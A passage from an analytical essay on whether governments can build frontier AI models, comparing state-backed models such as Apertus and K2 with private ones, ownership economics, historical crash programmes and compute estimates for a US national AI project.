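| Falcon 180B, September 2023 | Technology Innovation Institute | Up to 4,096 Nvidia chips, rented from Amazon; cost – | 180bn weights; 3.5tn tokens | MMLU: 70 (GPT-4: 86) |
| Intern-S1, July 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | – | 241bn weights; 5tn tokens on top of Alibaba's model | GPQA Diamond: 77 (Grok 4: 88) |
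| Apertus 70B, September 2025 | ETH Zurich, EPFL, CSCS | Up to 4,096 Nvidia chips, public; about $12m | 70bn weights; 15tn tokens | GPQA: 31 (GPT-5: 86 on Diamond) |
| EuroLLM 22B, December 2025 | European consortium | Nvidia chips, public; cost – | 22bn weights; 4tn tokens | GPQA: 32 (GPT-5.2: 92 on Diamond) |
| K-EXAONE, January 2026 | LG, in a state contest | Nvidia chips, with state support; cost – | 236bn weights; 11tn tokens | Index: 32 (GPT-5.2: about 50) |
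| Sarvam 105B, February 2026 | Sarvam AI, with state support | Nvidia chips, subsidised; cost – | 105bn weights; 12tn tokens | GPQA Diamond: 79 (Gemini 3.1 Pro: 94) |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, July 2026 | ETH Zurich, EPFL, CSCS | Nvidia chips, public; cost – | 70bn weights; 17tn tokens in all | GPQA: 32 (Gemini 3.1 Pro: 94 on Diamond, in February) |
| K2 Horizon, September 2026 | MBZUAI | – | 375bn weights; data – | Index: 31 (GPT-6 Astra: 53, perhaps on another version) |

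None of these models was demonstrably at the frontier when it came out. PanGu-α and WuDao 2.0 had more weights than GPT-3, but nobody showed that they were better. Falcon 180B led the open models of its day, which is a lower standard than being at the frontier.

One measure of the lag is how much earlier a private model reached the same score. Falcon 180B matched GPT-3.5 on general knowledge about ten months after GPT-3.5's public launch. Intern-S1 matched a GPQA Diamond score that OpenAI had announced for its o1 model ten months earlier, and Sarvam reached it after 17 months. In Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, an engineer at the Swiss AI company Artificialy estimated that the first Apertus was about two years behind. GPQA scores suggest a longer lag, since Apertus scored 31 per cent two and a half years after the March 2023 release of GPT-4, which scored 39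 per cent. So the lag ranges from under a year to nearly three years. The shorter lags are somewhat doubtful, because they rest on developers' own tests and because distillation can raise a model's test scores more than its ability at real work.

Private firms with public money look better than public laboratories when Sarvam and LG are compared with Apertus and EuroLLM, but a state university in the UAE is an exception. Its model, K2 Think V2, has the same number of weights as Apertus 1.5. With both models in thinking mode, Xu and colleagues measured 59.6 per cent for K2 on GPQA and 30.1 per cent for Apertus. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, K2 scored 74.6 and Apertus 21.7.

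Compute also doesn't explain why Apertus is weaker than similar open projects. By the rule of thumb, training Olmo 3 took about a sixth as many operations as training Apertus 1.5. Yet a later version, Olmo 3.1, beats Apertus 1.5 on most of the knowledge, mathematics and coding tests that the Swiss team ran. The difference probably comes from the developers' training goals and the data they were willing to use. K2's developers concentrated on mathematics, coding and science. About 40 per cent of the Swiss team's original data was in languages other than English, and the team left out every website whose owner had objected to AI crawlers, even where older copies existed.

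The table also reflects a selection effect. Its private models are the most successful from a large number of companies, many of which have built mediocre models or given up, while there are perhaps a dozen state projects. The average private developer might not look much better than MBZUAI. This matters little to a government that wants the best available model, but it makes the table weaker evidence about the effects of public ownership itself.

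### Judged by their own aims

Defenders of these projects say the projects have other goals. Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", says Schlag in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Its aims were openness, support for Swiss and minority languages, and independence from foreign suppliers. Other governments give similar reasons for building their own models.

Apertus does best on openness. The team published its data, code, methods and intermediate versions along with the weights. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an outside evaluation, gave the public summary of Apertus's training data 87 out of 100 for transparency, though some sections did worse on clarity. Swissinfo reports four million downloads, which are weak evidence of use, as well as at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derived versions. One of these versions, for South-East Asian languages,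 is by AI Singapore, whose team chose Apertus because it needed to know exactly what had gone into the model. The team's leader, Leslie Teo, points out that a fully open developer has to forgo some data, which makes the model worse.

The K2 series has a weaker claim to being fully open. MBZUAI (2026) announced K2 Horizon as fully open, including its training data, as did the state news agency WAM in *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026). A day later, Cornelißen (2026) found in *K2 Horizon* that the licence was in order but the promised data was still missing.

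Switzerland's Apertus has a mixed record on local languages and knowledge. It translated between German and all six written varieties of Romansh, the smallest national language, better than Llama 3.3 did. The canton of Ticino is moving its automatic translation of administrative documents to Apertus, partly because its migration office would rather not send personal papers abroad. But on SwitzerlandQA, the project's own test of knowledge about Switzerland, Apertus 1.5 scored 69.8 per cent, below Llama 3.3 (74.2), Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 (74.3) and Gemma 4 (77.8). A strong general model can answer questions about a small country better than a weaker one built there, so the argument for a national model has to rely on narrower gaps in general models, such as Romansh. Sarvam says its models beat similar-sized rivals in Indian languages, which is plausible, but the evidence comes from the company.

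Independence is the hardest aim to judge, because it can mean several things. Blick reports Schlag's argument that access to foreign AI is not guaranteed, and cites June 2026, when Anthropic blocked access to Claude because of US export controls. Nobody can withdraw Apertus from a Swiss office that has downloaded it. Even a mediocre model has some value as insurance against losing access. However, a government could get the same protection more cheaply by downloading gpt-oss-120b or a Chinese open-weight model, though it would then know less about the training data and have no team of its own to improve the model.

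Building successors would be harder. Apertus was trained on Alps, which runs on Nvidia chips. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), the engineers' account of that work, describes technical support from Nvidia and the American manufacturer HPE as "instrumental". Falcon 180B needed Amazon's data centres. Intern-S1 and the first K2 Think were built on Alibaba's models, and South Korea disqualified its largest internet company for borrowing from Alibaba's models too. The main exception in the table is PanGu-α, which used Huawei chips and dates from 2021.

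## Do private firms innovate better than governments?

As far as anyone knows, the public laboratories that have built AI models had far less compute than the leading companies, so their weaker results do not show that firms would still do better with equal resources. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes a strong case for private innovation in a 2026 essay against nationalising AI. The essay argues that markets reveal which methods and products work because many firms can try, and those that fail close or start again. Under state ownership, officials would decide which technical approaches deserved support, and even very able officials would back only a few, while firms in a market would try thousands.

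Private firms are supposed to innovate better because they face competition, can set pay and dismiss staff freely, buy what they need quickly, earn revenue to fund the next model, and tolerate failure. Some of these advantages come with private ownership, but others depend on rules that a government could change.

### Five supposed advantages

Competition in AI is strong. In *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024), Glenn Lockwood questions some critics' claim that it is weak, noting how many people in the industry work more than 60 hours a week. Lockwood worked on supercomputing at NERSC, a US government computing centre, and later joined Microsoft, so he has experience in both government and industry but also a stake in the answer.

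But rivalry and private ownership are different things. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny point out in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997) that several government-owned firms can compete with one another, and a private firm can be a monopoly. The United States set up Lawrence Livermore in 1952 partly to compete with Los Alamos, its first nuclear weapons laboratory. Some private laboratories have also done very well without much competition. Bell Labs, whose researchers invented the transistor, belonged to AT&T, which had a monopoly on most American telephone service. Sitaraman and Pascal argue in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) that regulation made this work, because AT&T had to meet public-service duties at regulated prices and its regulated profits supported the laboratory. They acknowledge that others think competition would have produced more.

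Lockwood considers staff the biggest obstacle to public AI. To compete with industry, a government would have to pay some researchers more than the president, who earns $400,000. He also complains that poor performers can keep a government salary for life with no important duties, which demoralises everyone around them. These problems come mostly from civil-service rules. A contractor, UT-Battelle, runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory and employs its staff. Lockwood was a contractor too, and his employer kept paying him when Congress failed to pass a budget. So governments already have a way to hire scientists outside the civil service, although matching frontier developers' pay would still be politically awkward.

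Public purchasing is slow. Discovery, Oak Ridge's next large supercomputer, will arrive in 2028 under what the Department of Energy calls its "traditional procurement model". In *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt*, Lockwood (2024) blames slow purchasing on the lengthy reviews before each large purchase. He accepts that buying faster means paying more for the same performance, and says AI companies are betting that the speed is worth it. The department can move faster. Construction of Equinox, a machine with 10,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory, was to begin immediately and finish the following year, according to the local radio station Cities 92.9. But public buyers also matter less to chipmakers than they used to. *HPC In An AI World* (2026), an essay on scientific supercomputing, describes AI data centres as the largest buyers of leading chips. A public AI project would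 have to compete with these much bigger customers for the same chips.

Revenue is more closely tied to ownership. A company that sells a popular model earns money for the next one and learns what users want, while a tax-funded laboratory depends on legislators. In his running notes, *government's role in AI*, Lockwood cites an 8 per cent swing in the US National Science Foundation's budget as a sign of weak commitment. In his critique, he asks what would happen to a public data centre full of GPUs during a budget shutdown. But private AI started with investors' money rather than revenue. In 2024, Lockwood wrote that the industry had no clear path to net profit, and investors were funding it anyway. A government could be as patient if it committed money for ten years at a time, but few do.

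Tolerating failure means being willing to start projects that may not work, and also being willing to stop them. The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied the difficulty of stopping projects in socialist economies. In *Economics of Shortage* (1980) he described firms with a "soft budget constraint", which can expect someone, usually the state, to cover their losses. Suppose a project has cost 10 million, is going badly, and needs another 10 million to produce something worth 12 million. The first 10 million is already spent, so it makes sense to finish. But the whole project then costs 20 million and returns 12 million, and a manager who can count on getting the second 10 million has little reason to avoid weak projects. In 1998, Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu argued that a state which finds it hard to stop projects will screen them more strictly at the start, and so will reject some promising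 but unusual ones.

Political pressure can keep a loss-making operation open. In a recent American example from the R Street Institute, the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Private owners can tolerate losses too, and a laboratory inside a rich company may survive years of poor results. But its parent can run out of money or patience, which takes longer to happen to a state.

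### Who keeps the gain from an idea?

Hart and colleagues analyze how ownership affects a manager's incentives in services such as prisons, which a government can run itself or contract out. The manager can put effort into cutting costs or improving quality. Cutting costs may also damage quality, for example if a prison hires cheaper guards. No contract can specify every aspect of quality in advance, so the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

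A private manager can cut costs without asking anyone and keeps the whole saving, while the government bears any damage. To earn more for better quality, however, he has to negotiate a higher price with the government, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. A public manager needs approval for both kinds of change, so he bargains over the net gain, after any damage to quality. He is also in a weaker position, because the government could replace him and still use part of his idea. If *e* is effort spent on cutting costs and *i* is effort spent on quality, the two managers and society gain:

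private manager: c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i

public manager: ½λ[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i

society: c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

Here *c* is the cost saving, *b* is the damage to quality, and *β* is the value of a quality improvement minus its costs. The share of the gain that depends on this particular manager is *λ*, which is 1 if he is irreplaceable and 0 if anyone could carry out his idea.

The following numbers are made up, and set *λ* at one half, so that the public manager receives a quarter of any net gain.

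| Idea | Value or saving | Damage to quality | Effort | Net gain to society | Private manager receives | Public manager receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve quality | 12 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 6, so he does it | 3, so he does not |
| Cut costs harmlessly | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10, so he does it | 2.5, so he does not |
| Cut costs harmfully | 10 | 8 | 3 | −1 | 10, so he does it | 0.5, so he does not |

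The private manager carries out the good ideas and the bad one, while the public manager does nothing. In the model, costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality can be higher or lower. Private ownership is better if cutting costs does little harm to quality. Public ownership is better if the harm nearly cancels the saving and either quality improvements matter little or public managers are hard to replace.

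The theory fits frontier AI only partly, because it assumes a single buyer, the government, while AI companies have millions of customers. Hart and colleagues note that if customers can judge quality and choose among competing suppliers, a private supplier loses money when quality falls, so it has an incentive to maintain quality. Programmers quickly notice when an AI model writes bad code, but they can't easily tell how well its developer protects the weights or how carefully it tests for dangerous abilities. Much of the harm from carelessness would also fall on people who aren't customers. So the theory favours private firms for capabilities that users can see, but gives a reason to worry about safety and security.

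If a researcher's know-how is tacit and leaves with her, the government can't use her ideas after replacing her, so *λ* is close to 1. In the model, public and private managers then have equally strong incentives to improve quality. But this assumes that a public researcher can bargain for half the value of her work, which government pay scales generally prevent.

### State-owned companies before and after sale

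The best-known evidence on ownership comes from privatisation, mostly of utilities, banks, airlines and manufacturers. Many studies compare a company's results before and after the government sells it. *The Financial and Operating Performance of Newly Privatized Firms* (Megginson, Nash and van Randenborgh, 1994) compares averages for the three years before and the three years after the sale for 61 companies in 18 countries. Profits rose from about 5.5 to 8 per cent of sales, and employment did not fall.

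*From State to Market* (Megginson and Netter, 2001) surveyed this and many other studies and concluded that privatisation "works" in most settings, in that firms become more efficient and more profitable. The abstract of an earlier version went further and claimed "conclusive evidence" that private firms outperform state-owned ones. Nellis, in *Privatization in Developing Countries*, also found positive effects on firms in most cases, with a caveat about how the benefits were distributed.

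Before-and-after comparisons can mislead because governments may sell their healthiest companies first, and they often open the market to competitors at about the same time. Some of the improvement may therefore come from competition. Estrin, Hanousek and colleagues reviewed the evidence from former communist countries, where governments sold thousands of firms, and gave more weight to studies that properly isolated the effect of privatisation. Privatisation mostly helped in Central Europe, and more so when the buyers were foreign. In Russia and other former Soviet states, sales to domestic owners had no clear effect or a negative one. The result evidently depends on who the new owners are and on the laws and markets around them.

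Higher profits do not necessarily mean more innovation, since a firm can raise profits by cutting research. Federico Munari and Maurizio Sobrero found that a few dozen European companies privatised in the 1980s and 1990s spent less on research relative to their size after the sale, but obtained more and better patents. *From "Made in China" to "Innovated in China"* (Shang-Jin Wei, Zhuan Xie and Xiaobo Zhang, 2017) found that Chinese state-owned firms received more subsidies, while private firms got more patents for their research spending. Both studies suggest that state-owned firms are less productive at research. They are weaker evidence about AI, because frontier developers keep their most valuable methods secret instead of patenting them, and state-owned companies such as telephone operators are not much like research laboratories.

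### What governments have invented

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, argued in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that governments have often taken the early risks in new technologies, with private investors following later. Her best-known example is the iPhone, which uses the internet, satellite positioning, a touchscreen and the Siri voice assistant, all developed with substantial public funding. One reason governments fund early work is that firms tend to do too little basic research, because the results spread and the firm that pays for it collects only part of the benefit.

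In *The Returns of Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens examine all significant changes in research funding at five US federal agencies since the Second World War. They attribute about a quarter of business productivity growth in that period to government-funded research. Lockwood quotes this estimate in his notes, although he doubts that the government can add much to large language models. But the estimate is for research the government funded, and universities and companies did much of that work.

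The US government supported the technology behind ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, for years before there was a market, but it relied on a private firm for much of the engineering. In the 1960s ARPA, the defence department's research agency, wanted to connect the computers of the researchers it funded. It chose packet switching, a then unproven technology that cuts messages into small pieces and sends each one separately. AT&T, which ran most of the telephone network, had shown little interest in the idea. ARPA hired a private company, Bolt Beranek and Newman, to build the switching computers, and the first four sites were online by the end of 1969. The network adopted the internet's present basic protocols in 1983, and companies took over most of the internet in the 1990s.

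British government scientists discovered public-key cryptography entirely in-house. It lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and online payments depend on it. James Ellis, at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had the idea by 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. Researchers at Stanford and MIT reinvented these methods and published them in 1976 and 1977. GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997.

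So the public record can understate what governments invent. Secrecy can also limit an invention's use. GCHQ made little use of the idea, while the published versions became the basis of an industry. Governments might also have secret AI methods. But Cocks worked out his method in an evening without any equipment, whereas a frontier training run needs a huge data centre. Secretly finding a better algorithm is therefore much more plausible than secretly training a frontier model.

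Public and private teams competed to sequence the human genome. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to spend $3 billion over 15 years. It mapped large pieces of DNA first and then sequenced each piece. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and an equipment maker founded Celera, which promised to finish within three years for about a tenth of the public project's budget. Celera broke the whole genome into random fragments, sequenced them and used computers to assemble the results. The public project responded by speeding up and bringing its deadlines forward. The two sides jointly announced drafts in June 2000, and the public project completed its version in 2003.

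Competition from Celera made the public scientists faster, which supports the argument about rivalry. But the public project released its data daily, and Celera used them in its own assembly while restricting the data it produced. Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found that these restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent, based on a comparison of genes Celera had held under its own terms with genes in the public domain.

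Lockwood thinks this history shows that the US government innovates when there is no commercial interest in doing something. ARPANET fits that view fairly well, since AT&T did not want it. The genome fits less well, because a company did want to sequence it, yet the public project produced the version that scientists mostly use. AI is more like the genome because companies want to build it, but private spending on AI is far larger than public spending.

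### The argument over public AI

Sitaraman, a law professor, and Pascal, a former White House official, want the US government to build its own AI. The government would own data centres, organise public data, train models and hire many more specialists. Sitaraman and Pascal also want rules like those for public utilities, for example to keep chipmakers, cloud companies and model developers separate. They think existing programmes are too small and too dependent on industry. The National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, relies partly on time donated by companies, and the defence department's AI platform runs on a private cloud.

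Sitaraman and Pascal argue mainly that having its own AI would make a government less dependent on private companies. Elon Musk's control of Starlink, the satellite network Ukraine has used in its war with Russia, gave him influence over a conflict in which the US government had its own policy. A government with its own AI would be harder to pressure or overcharge, because it could bring work in-house. It could also concentrate on problems with little commercial return, and its AI specialists could judge what contractors were offering. Sitaraman and Pascal expect "mission-driven staff" to cost less than industry's.

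Lockwood calls this last claim "patently absurd". He is right about a full frontier laboratory, though Britain's AI Security Institute has used its mission to attract a small, strong team at lower pay. Neither side has much evidence on speed. Sitaraman and Pascal assert that developing AI in-house is faster than contracting, and Lockwood replies that this is untrue.

Lockwood's stronger objection is that Sitaraman and Pascal overlook what already works. The US national laboratories have bought leading supercomputers from companies such as IBM and HPE for decades. Much of the software for training models, including the widely used PyTorch, is open source, and governments can contribute to it. He therefore sees little point in the government duplicating an entire industry, even for safety research, where he would rather it worked with developers. The British institute's access to models before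 release suggests that such cooperation can be extensive. But that access depends on the developers' consent, and Sitaraman and Pascal worry about this kind of dependence.

Events have since supported their view on that point. Lockwood asked when a major technology company had ever withheld an important product over a political disagreement with the government, and couldn't imagine a successful one doing so. Sixteen months later, Anthropic was in an open dispute with the Pentagon over the terms on which the military could use its models.

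Lockwood also doubts that public machines are reliable enough. He would "love to see" one of the government's top supercomputers train a trillion-parameter model to completion, instead of running a few steps and publishing a paper. The Swiss have since fully trained a model, Apertus, on a public supercomputer, but it has only 70 billion parameters.

### The missing attempt

Sitaraman and Pascal cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo as proof of what the US government can do when it tries. No government is known to have tried to build general AI at frontier scale. The Energy Department's proposed AI programme, FASST, had a budget request of $455 million, less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Oak Ridge researchers assembled 20 or 30 billion tokens of text for one of their language models, according to FedScoop. Swiss developers used at least 500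 times as many for their Apertus model.

The record of state-built models therefore reflects both inability and lack of effort. Governments may have reasonably decided that companies would build frontier AI anyway and sell it to them. But the failings that critics describe can also cause weak effort. A state that can't promise several years of funding, or pay researchers what they could earn elsewhere, will not mount a serious attempt. In that case, asking how a public laboratory would perform with the same chips and money as a company ignores much of the laboratory's handicap.

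Solstice, another planned machine at Argonne, could provide better evidence. Cities 92.9 reports that it will have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and that scientists will use the new Argonne systems to train "frontier models" for open science. At about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, Solstice would be roughly as fast as xAI's Colossus was in early 2025, when it had 200,000 older chips. It could complete one of the largest training runs of mid-2025 in about ten weeks if no other scientists used it during that time.

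## Could a crash government programme catch up?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. This was the Commission's top recommendation that year (Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*). The plan still relied on private developers. The Commission wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give their supplies the highest priority rating. Congress has not set up such a programme.

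### Two precedents

The table compares a crash programme for AI with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which put people on the Moon.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Crash AI programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1942 to 1946; first test 31 months after final approval | 1960 to 1973; first landing eight years after Congress agreed to fund it | About two and a half years in Berg and Ho's estimate |
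| Total cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion | Unknown |
| Peak share of US GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% | Companies already invest 1.4% |
| Peak staff | About 130,000 | More than 400,000 | Probably thousands of specialists, plus construction workers |
| Contractors | Built and ran most of the plants | Supplied about nine-tenths of the staff | Would supply chips and data centres, and probably models |
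| Private rival already ahead | No | No | Yes, several |

The costs and GDP shares come from the Congressional Research Service's 2009 comparison, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The first budget for the bomb was about $148 million, but the project ended up costing $2.2 billion in the money of the time. In 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding without knowing what it was for, which no peacetime AI programme could expect.

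Both programmes relied heavily on contractors. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the project's workforce to that of the American car industry. Turnover was high, and the contractors hired more than 600,000 people in all. According to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, NASA had 36,000 civil servants in 1966, while contractors employed 376,700 people on the programme in 1965. Contracts took 80 to 90 per cent of NASA's budget. A government AI programme that hired companies to do most of the work would therefore be organised much like these two.

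The bigger difference is that no company was already selling atomic bombs in 1942 or Moon flights in 1961. The government could recruit most of the people who understood the problem because few had better job offers. A government AI programme would start behind several companies and would have to recruit their staff or contract the work to the companies themselves.

Both programmes also had a fixed goal. Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* puts the peak workforce at 390,000 people in industry, 33,000 in NASA's centres and 10,000 in universities. The total had already fallen by 190,000 in the year of the first landing. A state that wants frontier AI has to keep producing new models, so it can't disband the team after the first success.

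The Congressional Research Service compares the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme with federal energy research since the 1973 oil crisis, which cost $118 billion over 35 years and which most observers consider less successful. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one clear goal and one customer, the government, while energy research had several conflicting goals and its results had to sell on a private market. AGI is a vaguer goal than the bomb or the Moon landing, and most customers for AI are private, so in these respects a crash AI programme looks more like the energy research.

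### What the same effort would cost now

Berg and Ho calculate that 0.4 per cent of US GDP was about $122 billion in 2025. They also use 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion, which includes all of NASA's spending at its peak, not only Apollo's.

As a share of GDP, the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026 is about six times the Manhattan Project's peak and three times NASA's. By Epoch AI's narrower measure, American AI investment is 1.4 per cent of GDP, three and a half times the Manhattan Project's peak.

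However, the companies divide that money between them. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about $50 billion, so a government spending $122 billion a year could still become the largest single developer. To outspend the whole industry, it would have to go well beyond its historical precedents.

Adjusting only for inflation gives a much smaller figure of about $33 billion in today's money for the entire Manhattan Project, because prices have risen by roughly half since 2008. That is less than one year of OpenAI's compute spending. The inflation-adjusted figure is a better guide to what the project could buy, though share of GDP is a better guide to political effort.

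### Epoch AI's estimate

In a July 2025 article for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho estimated that a US government project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That was about 500 times the largest run known when they wrote. They assumed that the project would have ample political support, pool the private sector's chips and spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

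One of their calculations starts with money. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, and 80 per cent of that goes on hardware. An Nvidia H100 performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second per dollar, and later chips improve on this by 30 per cent a year. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, at 40 per cent utilisation. A final factor of two comes from using less precise numbers, which the chips process twice as fast:

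0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The other calculation starts with chips. Berg and Ho extrapolated Nvidia's sales and concluded that pooling the AI chips in the United States would give the project the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. They estimated that the resulting training run would use about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, although the assumptions in the formula above would give a little under 2 × 10²⁹.

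Berg and Ho estimated that these chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 gigawatts. Large power plants usually take around five years to build, but American companies were already planning to add 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first, or take power from existing plants near a large data centre. They therefore expected chips to run short before electricity did.

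Data from 2026 make their chip estimate look cautious. Epoch AI's ownership figures imply that the five largest American owners already had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. These companies would need to slightly less than double that stock in two years to reach 27 million. But they use many of these chips to serve customers, and a project that took them all would shut down most commercial AI for the length of the training run.

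Supplying enough electricity looks harder than Berg and Ho thought. The largest data centre expected in November 2026 can draw about one gigawatt, a seventh of what their project would need at a single site. The project could link several sites instead. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a network of sites with 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable and more than 10 gigawatts of power, which could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days. That run would do a quarter of the computation in Berg and Ho's run and need about a third more power. Part of the difference is that Berg and Ho assume more efficient future chips. Their power figure also assumes 40 per cent utilisation, and it may be too low because chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed usually draw far more than 40 per cent of peak power.

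The timetable has also slipped, because no such project began in 2025. A government can no longer fit in three years of spending before the end of 2027. It could still come close to that date only by pooling chips that companies already had.

If the project succeeded on time, it would have a useful but temporary lead. If the largest training runs kept growing 4.2 times a year from their mid-2025 size, companies would reach about 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 11 times larger, equivalent to a lead of a little over a year and a half at that growth rate.

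### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing to a national AI project in the United States is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. It directs the Department of Energy to build a shared platform of computers, data and AI tools. Scientists are to train models on the government's scientific datasets and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The order doesn't require anyone to build a general frontier model, and all of the work depends on funding from Congress.

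The Genesis Mission mainly funds applied science. In the mission's first year, the Department of Energy received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, national laboratories 87 and companies 19, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*. Twelve larger follow-on projects received $159 million (ExecutiveGov, *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*, 2026). They include a simulated copy of a fusion device, new ways to extract rare-earth elements and a fivefold expansion of a database of RNA structures.

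The department's laboratories provide the machines, with substantial help from industry. Power Magazine's *The Genesis Mission* lists Argonne's 10,000-chip cluster and a similar one from AMD and HPE at Oak Ridge, both due in 2026. Argonne's much larger Solstice would follow in 2027. Scientists can also use Aurora, an existing Argonne supercomputer.

Companies supply the frontier models. Darío Gil, the mission's director, told Power Magazine that the laboratories would customise these models for physics, chemistry and other sciences. The laboratories also train surrogate models, which learn from the results of slow simulations and predict new results thousands of times faster. Brookhaven National Laboratory expects one such model to finish an analysis of the Texas power grid in two months instead of 20 years.

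Gil defines success as achieving, within three to five years, 50 to 100 breakthroughs on the scale of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. This goal is easier to measure than AGI, though people will disagree about which results qualify.

By November 2026 about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies had committed another $2.5 billion, mostly as computing time and access to models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The companies include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Wilkinson 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Both houses of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468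 million for work related to the mission in 2027, and the department has to operate at the previous year's funding level until Congress agrees on a budget. Gil says the mission is "limited by funding". Matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would take about 260 times the Senate's figure.

### Three designs

A government that wanted to go further could run everything itself, pay companies to do the work, or share the project with allies.

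*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a project under the US government's direct control. The government might not need to buy the companies, because it could use the Defense Production Act to claim so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. It is unclear whether the law would allow this. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea, but proposes ways to make one safer. A board of technical experts would have legal power to block new training runs, and both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A separate team would estimate the risks, so that the people managing them did not assess their own work.

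In a public-private partnership, the government sets the goal and pays, and companies keep their staff and methods. The Commission's proposal and Apollo both fit this description. The government gets results sooner because the teams already exist, but its own officials learn less, and it still depends on its contractors.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between companies and a group of countries led by the United States. It would begin with a pilot project, grow if that went well, and later absorb the remaining private projects. Members would get access to advanced chips, and training would take place in heavily guarded facilities. Belfield thinks other countries would see it as more legitimate and less threatening than a project run by a single state or a large company. An alliance could also include countries whose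 firms dominate parts of the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan.

Belfield expects that setting up the institutions in his paper could take years or decades, which makes an allied consortium a poor candidate for a crash programme. The research group Forethought has drafted a treaty, in *An international project to develop AGI*, but describes it as work in progress that it doesn't plan to continue.

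### One project or several?

Pooling chips would give a single project an immediate advantage. Berg and Ho estimate that it would multiply the compute available to the largest developer by four or five. At the recent growth rate, an increase of that size takes about a year.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) lists several delays that could offset this gain. A centralised project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer competing teams might have fewer good ideas. China might centralise its own developers in response, try harder to steal the model, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Forethought does not claim to know whether the project would be faster overall.

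Pooling compute would give a government project a one-off gain, but the loss of rivalry between companies would slow it every year. Suppose pooling multiplies compute by 4.5, but the project's compute then grows only threefold a year, while that of separate companies would have grown 4.2-fold. The companies would have caught up after about four and a half years. The threefold figure is made up, but the example shows why pooling suits a government that needs one very large run soon better than one that wants to stay ahead for a decade.

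A single project can include some competition. The Manhattan Project pursued uranium and plutonium bombs at the same time because nobody knew which fuel would be ready first. Forethought also expects some competition between teams within a project. But those teams would share a budget and leadership, so a leader who favoured the wrong method could underfund the others, whereas companies can look for a different investor.

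Forethought also considers security and the concentration of power. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could use the government's protection, but it would be a more attractive target. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would give too much power to one project and the government behind it. Forethought would be less worried by a central body that only pre-trained and tested models and was required to share models nearly as good as its best with companies, which would adapt and sell them. Companies would then still compete on products but not on pre-training, where pooling chips matters most.

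### What money can buy

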